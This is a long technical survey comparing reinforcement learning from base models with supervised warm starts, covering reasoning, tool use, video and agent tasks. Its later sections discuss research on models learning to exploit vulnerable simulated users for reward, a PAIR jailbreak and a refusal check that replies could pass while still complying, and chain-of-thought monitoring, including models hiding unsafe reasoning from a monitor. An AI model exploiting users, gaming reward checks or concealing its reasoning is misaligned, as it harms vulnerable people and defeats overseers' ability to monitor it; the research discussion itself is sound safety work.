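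But the added text included about 1.1 billion tokens of worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so the team had in effect moved the examples into pre-training. This approach is useful to a developer who controls pre-training, and it fits the Olmo 3 team's experience with reasoning data in mid-training. The result doesn't show that a model can learn competition mathematics from rewards without seeing such examples at any stage of training.

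Sampling more responses per question didn't make up for a weak start either. A separate experiment with OLMo2 1B compared groups of 5 and 64 responses, both on questions the model usually failed and on questions it solved fairly often. Both group sizes reached about the same final accuracy. The model learned more from each question with 64 responses, but training used far more compute. Groups of 5 were more compute-efficient, especially on the hard questions.

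The number of solutions per question changed the ranking. The full collection has about 23 per question, and SFT alone on all of them beat both reinforcement learning and SFT followed by reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32. For pass@1, the best recipe was SFT on all the solutions followed by reinforcement learning. Training on many solutions to the same problem apparently gave the model a range of approaches that it didn't find by exploring. Few developers have 23 good solutions per question, so the single-solution comparison is more realistic, but it also puts the warm start at a disadvantage.

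On six general benchmarks outside mathematics, SFT lowered scores by an average of 4 to 8 points, whether the model trained on one solution per question or all of them, while reinforcement learning left scores almost unchanged. Part of the difference may come from the learning rate, which was 40 times as high in the SFT runs.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

The Harvard results also bear on a dispute over whether reinforcement learning sharpens a model or expands its abilities. Sharpening makes a model more reliable but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems once in five tries, so its average pass@1 is 20% and its pass@32 is nearly 100%. If training makes it always solve one problem and never the other, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@32 falls to 50%. In expansion, pass@k rises even when $k$ is large.

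*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning with checkable answers mainly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. It found that base models, given enough tries, catch up with their trained versions and even overtake them. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* attributes this to the preceding SFT rather than to reinforcement learning itself. In its experiments, reinforcement learning straight from a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while reinforcement learning after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

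The SFT stage had raised pass@32 substantially before reinforcement learning lowered it slightly, so "SFT causes sharpening" overstates this useful finding. Compared with the original checkpoint, the warm start also raised both scores, and from 10 billion tokens its pass@32 on GSM8K was about the same as the cold start's. The two routes differ mainly in which stage raises pass@32.

A rise in pass@32 also doesn't prove that a model has found new solutions. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@32 of about 28% on that problem. If its success rate rises to 10%, its pass@32 rises to about 97%, although it may be using the same solution as before. An early checkpoint with a pass@1 of 2% has a lot of room to improve in this way. Showing that a solution is new would require problems that the base model fails in hundreds or thousands of tries.

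Sharpening doesn't seem to need SFT either. Yue, Chen and colleagues' tests included Qwen2.5 base models trained directly with reinforcement learning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (a different Yue) likewise saw pass@128 rise only on problems harder than those in their models' pre-training. But the cold starts on Mistral-Small-24B and Olmo 3 both raised pass@k.

Plausibly, range grows when the base model is weak relative to the questions, and shrinks or stays the same when the model could already solve most of them within $k$ tries. That would explain why young 1-billion-parameter checkpoints expanded and strong Qwen models didn't. The Harvard team suggests another explanation: it used the same questions for SFT and reinforcement learning, so the model had already seen a solution to each one. If that is the cause, using fresh questions for reinforcement learning should restore some of the expansion.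 The team didn't test this, but it would be easy to try in any warm-started run.

### Teaching tool use to instruction-tuned models

When Wang and colleagues tried a cold start on a search task, their base model failed because it couldn't make valid tool calls. Instruction-tuned models usually can, but SFT still helps many of them. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two instruction-tuned models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to improve machine learning programs. The agent can edit and run code, and it can call diagnostic tools that check for problems such as missing data or a stalled training curve. It succeeds if its program beats the starting version by a set margin.

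For the warm start, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash produced 100 demonstrations for each of 80 training tasks, following advice about which tools to use and how to respond to their results. The team filtered the demonstrations and removed the advice, so the student's training data contained only the actions and the tools' results. Reinforcement learning then ran for 100 updates. The cold starts used the same reinforcement learning without the demonstrations.

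The team used two rewards. One paid only for final success. The other, called SPICE, added a score for each tool call:

$$d=\frac{1}{|a|}\log\frac{q(a\mid h,c)}{q(a\mid h)}$$

Here $a$ is the call, $|a|$ its length in tokens, $h$ the history so far, $c$ a summary of a verified solution, and $q$ a frozen copy of the current model. The score is positive when knowing a solution makes the call more likely. A 20-token call with a log-probability of −30 without the summary and −20 with it scores 0.5. (With several summaries, SPICE averages the scores.)

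The table gives success rates in percent, first on 25 new versions of familiar tasks, then on 10 tasks with new data sources or prediction targets.

| Training | 8B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 / 20.0 | 35.6 / 31.0 |
| SFT only | 38.4 / 32.0 | 44.4 / 41.0 |
| Cold start, success reward | 29.6 / 24.0 | 41.2 / 36.0 |
| SFT, then success reward | 39.2 / 33.0 | 48.0 / 44.0 |
| Cold start, SPICE | 43.6 / 31.0 | 58.8 / 43.0 |
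| SFT, then SPICE | 52.4 / 36.0 | 69.2 / 48.0 |

The warm start scored higher than the cold start in every matched comparison, by 7 to 10 points on familiar tasks and 5 to 9 on new ones. SFT alone also beat the cold start with the plain success reward. On familiar tasks, however, the choice of reward mattered more than the demonstrations. Adding SPICE to the cold start raised scores on those tasks by 14 points for the smaller model and 17.6 for the larger, enough to overtake the warm start with the plain reward. On new tasks, the cold start with SPICE scored a point or two below that warm start.

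SPICE still needs examples, because its first solution summaries come from verified demonstrations. Like BLEUBERI, it uses examples to compute a reward instead of imitating them. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for the warm start. Yu and colleagues measured about 142 seconds per update for the larger model with the success reward, so 100 updates took around four hours on eight GPUs. It would have been practical to run the cold start for twice as long to check whether it was worse or just slower.

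Some of the advantage comes from the quality of the demonstrations, which Gemini produced with the help of advice and diagnostic tools. Without the advice, SFT alone took the 35B model to only 41.2% on familiar tasks and 35% on new ones, almost exactly what the cold start with the success reward achieved after 100 updates of reinforcement learning. When Gemini had no diagnostic tools either, the figures fell to 39.2% and 32%.

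The tool-calling vision model in *Think, Look, and Revise* also did better with SFT before reinforcement learning.

### Demonstrations that make a model worse

A warm start can also damage a capable model. In *VideoAuto-R1*, the video model Qwen2.5-VL performed better without SFT. The SFT data, which came from an earlier project called Video-R1 and contained written reasoning along with answers, made the model worse before reinforcement learning began. *VideoAuto-R1* also reports that good reasoning examples for video are expensive to collect and often noisy.

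The demonstrations may also have taught the model to write out its reasoning, which rarely helps on this task. The team tested Video-R1's own model, which also builds on Qwen2.5-VL, with and without written reasoning. On VideoMME, a general test of video understanding, it scored 64.3% with reasoning (386 tokens of output on average) and 64.6% without it (about 18 tokens). The original Qwen2.5-VL answered directly and scored 66.0%. On finding the moment in a video that matches a description, reasoning lowered the Video-R1 model's score from 42.0 to 34.9, compared with 52.9 for the original. Many video questions depend on seeing the right thing, which a long explanation doesn't help with. Reasoning did help Video-R1 a little on VideoMMMU, a benchmark of academic videos with more mathematics and physics.

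*ASTER* varied the demonstrations while keeping the reinforcement learning the same. It started from Qwen3-4B-2507-Thinking, which already reasons at length in text, and aimed to teach the model to use Python throughout a mathematics problem. From a cold start, the model ended up using tools very little. A second cold start rewarded correct answers only if the model had used a tool. Tool use rose at first, but the model often went back to solving the problem in text and running a trivial check at the end.

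Warm starts on two published datasets, in which most examples contain only one or two tool calls, did no better than the plain cold start. A warm start on 45,000 examples that the ASTER team generated, with many more long chains of calls, beat both cold starts, and the model kept using tools throughout training.

To find out why, the team split its own examples by the number of calls and repeated the training. The smallest set, 4,000 examples with at least nine calls each, gave the best result. The full set of 45,000 came second, followed by 37,000 with at most five calls, and 22,000 with at most one call came last. The number of examples therefore can't explain the ranking. Examples with many calls may also come from problems that need more exploration, and the experiment doesn't separate these two factors. Still, this is strong evidence that seed data should show the behaviour the developer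 wants in long runs.

A developer who chose seed data by accuracy right after SFT could well have rejected the best set, the long examples. On AIME 2025, the model scored 72.7% before any of this training, 54.6% after SFT on the long examples, and 85.0% after reinforcement learning. A smaller model went from 38.3% to 19.0% and then to 59.6%. The first score in each case is for reasoning without tools, so some of the final gain comes from having Python available.

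The same kind of demonstration can help on one task and hurt on another. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to imitate a larger one, Gemma 4 31B. On customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, imitation raised all three success rates, in one case from 24.5% to 50.4%. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it lowered them from 24–43% to 15–19%, even though the larger model succeeded 53% of the time. The small models trained this way kept searching for new items until they ran out of turns.

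An expert's successful run includes few of the mistakes a weaker model makes, so it gives little guidance on how to recover from them. Zeng and colleagues therefore had each small model attempt the tasks. The larger model then marked the wrong steps, explained the errors and supplied better actions. The small model was trained to write these explanations and corrections, and also trained on its own correct steps at a tenth of the weight. With these examples, success on WebShop rose to between 59% and 65%.

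In a test with one of the models, reinforcement learning also worked better from this checkpoint than from the original model or from one trained to imitate the expert's runs. A warm start beat going straight to reinforcement learning, but it relied on examples that few developers will have. The larger model needed reference actions and grading criteria to write good critiques. Without them, success on the customer-service tasks fell by an average of 7.5 points.

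### Designs and results side by side

The numbers in the last two columns are percentages or benchmark scores, in the same order for both kinds of start.

| Study | Starting model | Design | Cold start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | True base, 671B | Different compute, length limits and rewards | AIME 77.9; GPQA 75.8; LiveCodeBench 50.0; IF-Eval 46.6 | 74.0; 70.7; 63.5; 72.0 |
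| *RL Excursions*, GSM8K | True base, 1B, from 10 billion tokens | Same questions; every run to convergence | About equal | About equal |
| *RL Excursions*, MATH | True base, 1B and 4B | Same questions; every run to convergence | Lower | Higher |
| Yu and colleagues | Instruction-tuned, 8B and 35B | Same 100 updates with the success reward; familiar tasks | 29.6; 41.2 | 39.2; 48.0 |
| *Think, Look, and Revise* | Small vision model without SFT on the task | Reinforcement learning with or without SFT first | CVBench 75.3; CountBench 72.0 | 83.8; 74.9 |
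| *VideoAuto-R1* | Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-VL | Reinforcement learning with or without SFT first | 66.1; 71.2; 56.4 | 61.7; 64.3; 53.5 |
| *ASTER* | Reasoning-tuned, 4B | Same reinforcement learning, different seed data | At least as good as seed data with few tool calls | Better with long chains of calls |
| Zeng and colleagues | One small model that could already act as an agent | Reinforcement learning from three checkpoints | Lower | Higher after training on critiques |

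Most of these designs give both versions the same reinforcement learning but don't count the cost of the warm start. In the Harvard experiments, SFT took a few hours, while GRPO took several days. The main expense is producing the examples, which may require a stronger model, human editing or, as with R1, an earlier cold start. A developer running this comparison in-house could give the cold start extra updates equal in cost to producing the examples, and run both versions with several seeds. The developer could then compare scores after reinforcement learning, since ASTER's seed data made the model look worse until after that stage.

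## Safe behaviour and readable reasoning after a cold start

Most of those comparisons measure task performance. SFT examples usually also show a model when to refuse a request and set the style of its written reasoning. A cold start has no such examples, so the rewards have to produce both, or the developer has to accept whatever the base model already does.

### How safety training limits what rewards can reinforce

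GRPO and PPO are on-policy methods, so they train on responses the model has just written and can only reinforce behaviour that appears in them. This hinders learning when correct answers are missing from those responses, but it also means that a badly designed reward will seldom reinforce a harmful response that earlier safety training has made very rare.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tests this with simulated users. In its Therapy Talk environment, the model plays a life coach, and users bring it problems such as a temptation to drink. Another language model predicts the user's satisfaction, which serves as the reward. Half the users want an excuse to give in, and the prompt describes them as insecure and easily persuaded. The other half are open to reconsidering. A separate judge rates how strongly each reply encourages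 the harmful behaviour, from 1 to 10. The main measure is the gap between the two groups' ratings, which is large when a model learns to exploit vulnerable users but treats the others properly.

The team trained eleven instruction-tuned chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO. In Therapy Talk, larger models ended with much smaller gaps (the rank correlation between size and gap was −0.84). The team then ran the same training from a true cold start on two base models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B. Both developed gaps about as large as those of the smallest chat models. Chat models of the same size as the base models showed little or no exploitation, so model size can't explain the difference.

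The protection could come from how rarely a chat model produces harmful responses that training can reinforce. Each run included about 1,500 responses to vulnerable users. If a chat model encouraged drinking once in a thousand responses, the run would contain one or two examples to reinforce, compared with about 150 for a base model that did so once in ten.

Eshuijs and colleagues credit the chat models' safety training, which is the most natural reading. But chat models also follow instructions better, and the prompt tells the model that it is a therapist. A base model may respond less to that role, and so miss a cue for caution that a chat model would follow. Training a base model on ordinary instructions without safety examples would distinguish the two explanations, but the study did not do this.

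The models could earn a high reward without doing harm. Among the chat models' replies to vulnerable users in Therapy Talk, the harm rating explained only about 5% of the variation in reward. Asking the user questions raised the reward, while words of caution and advice to see a professional lowered it. The larger chat models mostly scored well by being warm and curious listeners.

The effect of size was reversed in the study's other two environments. In one, users asked a general chatbot whether to take up something harmful, such as smoking to lose weight, and in the other they asked for political opinions. Larger chat models exploited users more in both (correlations of 0.81 and 0.72). The prompt didn't state who was vulnerable, so a model had to infer it from the way the user wrote, and larger models were better at that. When the team told the model in the smoking environment that it was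 a therapist, described the vulnerable users openly and removed the differences in writing style, the pattern moved close to that of Therapy Talk. The reversal was found in chat models; the team trained the base models only in Therapy Talk, so we don't know how they would compare elsewhere.

A developer can't count on seeing the danger before training. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen chat model started with a gap of zero, like the 7B and 14B versions, and stayed there for the first half of the run. Its gap then rose above those of the two smallest models. Before training, the gap measured from 100 samples per model was at most weakly related to model size, although size was closely related to the gap that developed during training. Rare behaviour may partly explain this, since a response that appears once in 200 tries will usually be missing from 100 samples but would appear seven or eight times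 in 1,500.

The protection also depends on the training method. An earlier study with similar environments sampled 160 conversations at a time and trained on the best and worst ten, so even one unlikely harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that SFT and other training on text from outside the model bypass the protection altogether. A warm start can therefore add or remove restraint, depending on the examples.

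### A safety reward for a base model

If a base model has no safety training to limit its samples, the reward can at least favour safe responses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, tried this on the base model Qwen2.5-3B, in a version of their method called AlphaAlign-Zero. They used no example responses, only prompts with a label of harmful or harmless. The reward for response $o$ to prompt $x$ is

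$$R(x,o)=\begin{cases}r_f V_f(o)+r_a V_r(o) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful}\\ r_f V_f(o)-r_a V_r(o) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless}\end{cases}$$

Here $V_f$ is 1 if the response has the right format and 0 otherwise, $V_r$ is 1 if the answer is a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $r_f$ and $r_a$ are weights. A program detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot".

The training set had about 3,000 harmful prompts and about 3,000 harmless ones. With this balance, if the model refuses a share $h$ of the harmful prompts and a share $b$ of the harmless ones, the refusal terms average $r_a(h-b)/2$. This average is zero if the model refuses every prompt or none, and positive only if it refuses harmful prompts more often than harmless ones.

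The template partly replaces SFT. It includes an instruction to assess the safety of the question first, inside tags, and it supplies the sentence "Sorry, I can't comply" for unsafe questions. Because the refusal is already worded, the base model only has to learn when to use it, so successes should be fairly common from the start.

Training took fewer than 200 steps. Zhang and colleagues report that the model learned early on to recognise harmful requests, and that it refused harmless ones less and less often as training continued. It ended up considerably safer than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. That is impressive for so simple a reward, although the Instruct model was easy to beat on disguised requests. PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewording a request until the model complies, succeeded against it 67.7% of the time. On plain harmful requests from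 one benchmark, the Instruct model complied less than 1% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement.

The test has several weaknesses. A phrase check can't distinguish a refusal from a reply that apologises and then gives the instructions. The evaluation used the same phrase check before passing responses to a separate safety classifier, so it could miss a way of passing the check that the model had learned in training. Half of the harmful training prompts were disguised requests, which makes the results on other disguises less surprising. The experiment also covers only one small model, from a family whose base models already answer questions unusually well.

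AlphaAlign-Zero also has no reward for being useful. A reply to a harmless prompt gets the full reward if it has the right format and isn't a refusal, even if it is nonsense. The full AlphaAlign method adds a reward model for helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues found that general abilities suffered without it. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the full method cut the success rate of the PAIR attack from 67.7% to 4.6%, while the share of harmless requests that the model accepted rose from 88.9% to 91.3%. These figures support the reward, but they come from a warm start, because Zhang and colleagues tested the full method on instruction-tuned models.

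The AlphaAlign-Zero and Therapy Talk results are compatible. A base model seems to contain enough knowledge to recognise harm, and it learns to act on that knowledge if the reward favours doing so. It also learns to exploit people if the reward favours that, with less to restrain it. The safety of a cold start therefore depends heavily on the reward, including the labels. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone who swapped the labels could train a model towards harm just as easily. A developer who uses a learned reward would be wise to include labelled harmful prompts from the first step, and to test the result with users whose vulnerability shows only in how they write.

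### Mixed languages

R1-Zero, which was trained only on rewards for correctness and format, sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the base model's training on several languages, and says mixing was most common when the training prompts were in more than one language. DeepSeek says it added seed data to R1 for "primarily product-driven" reasons, because users find consistent, conversational reasoning easier to follow.

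Reinforcement learning can encourage language mixing because a reward for the final answer doesn't constrain the words that lead to it. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* that mixing increased across successive training checkpoints of one small model. Among responses to the same question, those that mixed languages were correct more often, so GRPO gave them higher advantages.

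They also measured mixing in finished models, using a Chinese version of MATH-500.

| Model | Answers with a switch | Switches per problem | Text not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

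QwQ-32B-Preview, which Alibaba trained with checkable rewards, mixed languages far more than the other Qwen models. On the English version of the test, mixing was rare or absent in all five models.

The last two rows seem to contradict DeepSeek's account, since R1-Zero switched languages less often than R1. Li and colleagues suggest that their sampling may explain this, because they always took the most likely next token, while DeepSeek samples at random. The last column partly reconciles the results with DeepSeek's account. R1-Zero rarely switched, but it wrote about twice as much of its text in the other language as R1 did, so it must have stayed in that language longer each time. R1 switched more often but only for a word or two at a time. The test may also have been too easy to show R1-Zero's worst mixing, because *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that mixing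 increases with task difficulty.

Li and colleagues tested whether mixing languages helps by blocking QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words when the question was in Chinese. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 points. On fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, the same restriction raised accuracy, perhaps because the model had seen most such questions in Chinese. The first result is good evidence that this model relied on English, but it probably overstates how much accuracy a model loses by keeping to one language, because a model trained under a language rule can adapt to it, and this one had never learned to work without the blocked words.

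### The language-consistency reward

DeepSeek's remedy in R1 was a further reward for the share of the reasoning in the right language:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

It adds this language score to the rest of the reward. If a tenth of a correct response is in the wrong language, the response loses only 0.1 and still ranks far above a wrong answer written entirely in English. The language score has the most influence when all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong. Suppose four correct responses have language scores of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two had been right and two wrong. A small reward can therefore keep the language consistent while rarely competing with correctness.

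DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had already fine-tuned on R1's data. Without the reward, the model's language consistency steadily declined during reinforcement learning. With it, consistency stayed stable, but coding scores were slightly lower, as mentioned earlier. SFT alone therefore did not prevent language mixing, since a model trained on clean examples still drifted between languages without a reward for consistency. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), on a model that reasons in Greek, cites a similar case. Rewarding only accuracy drove a small model's language consistency to zero, and adding a language term restored it with no loss of accuracy.

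A cold start could use the same reward from the first step, although DeepSeek's test doesn't show how well that would work on a base model. The reward also checks only language, so a response can repeat itself endlessly or become incoherent and still score 1 if every word is in the right language. Even with seed data and the language reward, DeepSeek found some of the output from R1's first reinforcement learning stage "chaotic and difficult to read". It filtered out responses with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks before using the rest for the next round of SFT.

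### Whether a monitor can follow the reasoning

Readable reasoning matters for safety because a person or a program can read it before the model acts and look for signs that the model intends harm. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists this monitoring as one of several layers of defence, along with safety training and tests of behaviour. Language mixing is a particular problem here because, as *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* reports, it occurs mainly in the reasoning. The final answer tends to stay in the user's language, so someone who read only the answers would hardly notice the mixing.

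Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a model has to write out its intermediate steps to succeed at a hard enough task, so a harmful plan that needs careful thought should leave traces in the text. They had a language model grade reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether the user could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the steps the answer needs). Reasoning in a language other than the prompt's gets 0 for legibility, and a mixture of languages gets about 2.

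On difficult benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% of the maximum for legibility and 98.1% for coverage. Qwen3-235B scored lowest of the five models, at 97.3% and 95.3%. These figures are reassuring for models that have been through full post-training, but they can't be extended to cold starts, because Emmons and colleagues didn't test R1-Zero or any similar model.

They also graded only responses with correct answers, to avoid confusing poor reasoning with poor presentation. After a cold start, that choice could hide a lot of unreadable reasoning. The Mistral-7B model in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, for example, produced some gibberish in several languages, and such a test would leave out any that ended in a wrong answer. A developer who wants to know what a monitor will have to read should grade all responses and report the correct and incorrect ones separately.

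A fault in how a model is hosted can also distort measurements of legibility. An earlier paper had reported that R1's reasoning was often illegible, with an average illegibility score of 4.3 from a GPT-4o judge. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code and type of question but ran R1 on a different company's servers. The average score fell to 2.28, the share of responses scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero, and the model answered more questions correctly. The first company's copy of R1 had probably been faulty, and the earlier paper's author accepted that the original setup had contaminated the results.

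In the original data, 71% of the most illegible responses ended in wrong answers. Nostalgebraist takes this as evidence that the strange text wasn't helping R1. The earlier author replied that such text could still help a model somewhat, even if clear reasoning would help it more, and that this would be a problem for monitors. The 71% figure isn't enough to decide between these views, since hard questions may cause both strange text and wrong answers.

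Researchers have nonetheless seen illegible reasoning in OpenAI's models, according to *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, another blog post. The post describes difficulty reproducing it in open models and says that language models are imperfect judges of it. Legibility also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that developers may use small, cheap models as monitors, so a strong model's reasoning has to be clear enough for a weaker one to follow.

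For a cold-started model, it makes sense to first confirm that the hosted copy reaches its expected accuracy, and to sample with the settings users will have. The intended monitor can then read the reasoning and try to predict the answer or spot planted mistakes, which is closer to what it will do in practice than scoring legibility.

Training can also affect how much of its reasoning a model writes down. In the final stage of R1, the safety reward model scored the reasoning as well as the answer. A model could raise that score by reasoning more safely or by leaving the unsafe parts out of what it wrote. R1-Zero's rewards didn't score the content of its reasoning, so its written reasoning might leave less out. This is a conjecture, and the advantage wouldn't be unique to cold starts, because a developer can also exclude the reasoning from the safety reward after a warm start.

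### Traits that come from a teacher

One argument for a cold start is that the model has no teacher whose habits it could pick up. When another model writes the SFT examples, the student may learn that model's errors and mannerisms along with its skills. Some traits may even pass through examples that show no sign of them, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on only the numbers, and it also began to name the cat as its favourite animal.

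Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is real but fragile. It depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The rank of these matrices limits how much they can change the model. In one experiment with wolves as the favourite animal, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training on the numbers. After training, it mentioned them in 9.1% at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead.

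The effect also depended on the system prompt, an opening instruction that identifies the model. The student was trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, and when the test omitted it, the figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. With a system prompt naming ChatGPT in both training and testing, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers at rank 8.

A developer who fine-tunes all the weights of an open model therefore has little reason to avoid a warm start because of hidden traits. The risk is harder to judge for commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation applies there.

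These experiments didn't compare warm starts with cold ones, and their students already followed instructions. A cold start can't pass on traits through SFT examples, because it doesn't use any, but whether the finished model has fewer inherited traits is untested. A base model may already have learned from other models' writing, as DeepSeek-V3-Base did from web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models. A learned reward also passes on the preferences of whoever trained it.

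### A human-like style

The other argument concerns trust. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often wrote "I", because DeepSeek chose a conversational style when it turned R1-Zero's responses into seed data. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this style may "elicit unwarranted trust", and stresses that the vivid reasoning reflects the company's design and doesn't show that the model has human-like intelligence.

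A cold start avoids that design, but it doesn't guarantee an impersonal style. In the best-known passage from R1-Zero's training, an "aha moment" interrupts the algebra, in what DeepSeek calls an anthropomorphic tone. The base model had presumably learned that style from text written by people. DeepSeek reports no experiment on whether readers trust R1's reasoning more than R1-Zero's, or whether they trust either too much. The concern is reasonable, but it supports using plainer seed data more than using none, since a developer can write clear, consistent examples without making the model sound like a person.

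## Partial warm starts and what developers now do

Several methods fall between using no examples and running a full supervised stage. Developers can have a cold-started model write examples for its successor, stop SFT early, teach missing skills during mid-training, or combine imitation with reward in each training step. All of these except mid-training count as warm starts under the definition used here, because the model imitates example responses. Each of the four avoids some of the cost of the usual sequence or some of the damage it can do.

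### Seed data from a cold-started model

DeepSeek used R1-Zero to write the first examples for R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes the procedure in enough detail to reproduce it. The team sampled several R1-Zero responses, at temperature 1, to each of thousands of varied reasoning questions. A program kept the responses with correct answers, using an algebra library to recognise equivalent expressions. Further rules removed responses that repeated themselves or mixed languages.

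People then rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural first-person style. A language model rewrote the rest, using these rewrites as examples in its prompt, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3 also translated passages in other languages into the language of the question. R1-Zero's summaries gave only the final answer, so V3 wrote a short solution for the reader, with instructions not to add steps missing from the reasoning.

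DeepSeek fine-tuned the original base model, rather than R1-Zero, on these examples for two or three epochs (passes through the data). The new model therefore gained R1-Zero's skill only as far as the examples conveyed it. After R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples from the resulting checkpoint, added about 200,000 on other subjects, and again fine-tuned the original base model, this time on the larger set.

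Keeping only correct answers skews the examples towards easy questions. With 16 samples per question, a question the model solves 90% of the time yields about 14 examples, and one it solves 10% of the time yields fewer than two. Limiting the number of examples per question prevents this.

The filter also needs a reliable checker. For programming, DeepSeek gathered 7,655 competition problems whose tests were not public and had an older model write programs to generate test cases. DeepSeek discarded tests that gave wrong results for solutions known to be correct, then selected tests that detected errors in solutions known to be wrong.

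R1's costs suggest that this option is cheap for a developer who already has a cold-started model, at least before counting the human work. But it is a weak reason to run a cold start if the developer can sample from another reasoning model.

DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors", and a conversational rewrite could remove that potential. A developer could measure any loss by fine-tuning one copy of the base model on the raw responses and another on the rewritten ones, then running the same reinforcement learning on both.

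### Stopping SFT early

Developers can limit how long a model imitates examples, whatever their source. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) tested this on agents that navigate simulated apps. Each app is a tree of screens joined by randomly named icons, so a model can't guess where an icon leads. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct for one to five epochs and ran the same reinforcement learning from each checkpoint. The one-epoch model started with a lower reward but learned faster and settled at the highest reward. The researchers suggest that it still produced varied responses and could adapt more easily.

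One epoch of SFT was probably much better than none, because the examples included all the single-click routes in the app. GPT-4o, which had no such training, completed under 2% of the interactive tasks, compared with 14% for the fine-tuned model. The evidence for stopping after one epoch comes from training curves in one simulated environment, and the starting model already followed instructions.

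In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best stopping point came much later. Qwen3 thinking models hardly ever used a Python interpreter when given one, and having it lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, from 66% to 58%. The team fine-tuned the model on solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, which calls the interpreter often and in small steps.

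At first the model copied only the form of the teacher's responses. It made many pointless calls, its accuracy fell, and more of its responses hit the length limit. Then the calls became useful, and both pass@1 and pass@8 rose. Later the model began to copy incidental features such as the teacher's response length, and its accuracy levelled off or fell.

Cheng and colleagues ran reinforcement learning from the checkpoints after 1, 8 and 16 epochs. The runs from epochs 1 and 16 eventually collapsed. Epoch 16 had a higher pass@1 than epoch 8, so a developer who chose by that score would have picked a checkpoint that failed. It also had about five times the mismatch between the token probabilities computed by the generating and training programs, the same kind of mismatch that made *Ring-Zero* unstable. The team therefore chooses checkpoints by pass@k and response length. Stability also depended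 on the number of updates per batch of responses, since training collapsed when the team made four instead of one.

The two studies don't conflict, because an epoch is a different amount of training on each dataset. A developer is therefore better off repeating the measurements than copying either number. They can save a checkpoint after every epoch, draw 16 or more responses to each of a few hundred held-out questions, and plot pass@8, response length and the share of truncated responses. A good starting point for reinforcement learning is the checkpoint where pass@8 has stopped rising and length hasn't begun to grow. The GUI result is a reason to also try a short run from an earlier checkpoint.

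Even brief SFT can damage skills that the examples leave out. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on solutions that used tools, its accuracy without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its responses hit the length limit. Some of these responses contained programs with invented outputs. Adding text-only solutions to the training data raised accuracy to 49.0%.

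### Moving the lessons into mid-training

Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) report in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that very long SFT stages have also reduced later gains from reinforcement learning at NVIDIA. Their recipe moves much of the learning into mid-training so that SFT can stay short. It starts from a finished base model and trains on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, long enough to hold most code repositories in full. About 41% of the tokens come from code changes and the issues behind them, 20% from repositories and 10% from records of agents at work. Another 20% repeats pre-training data to limit forgetting. The rest comes from edit histories, logs and other long documents.

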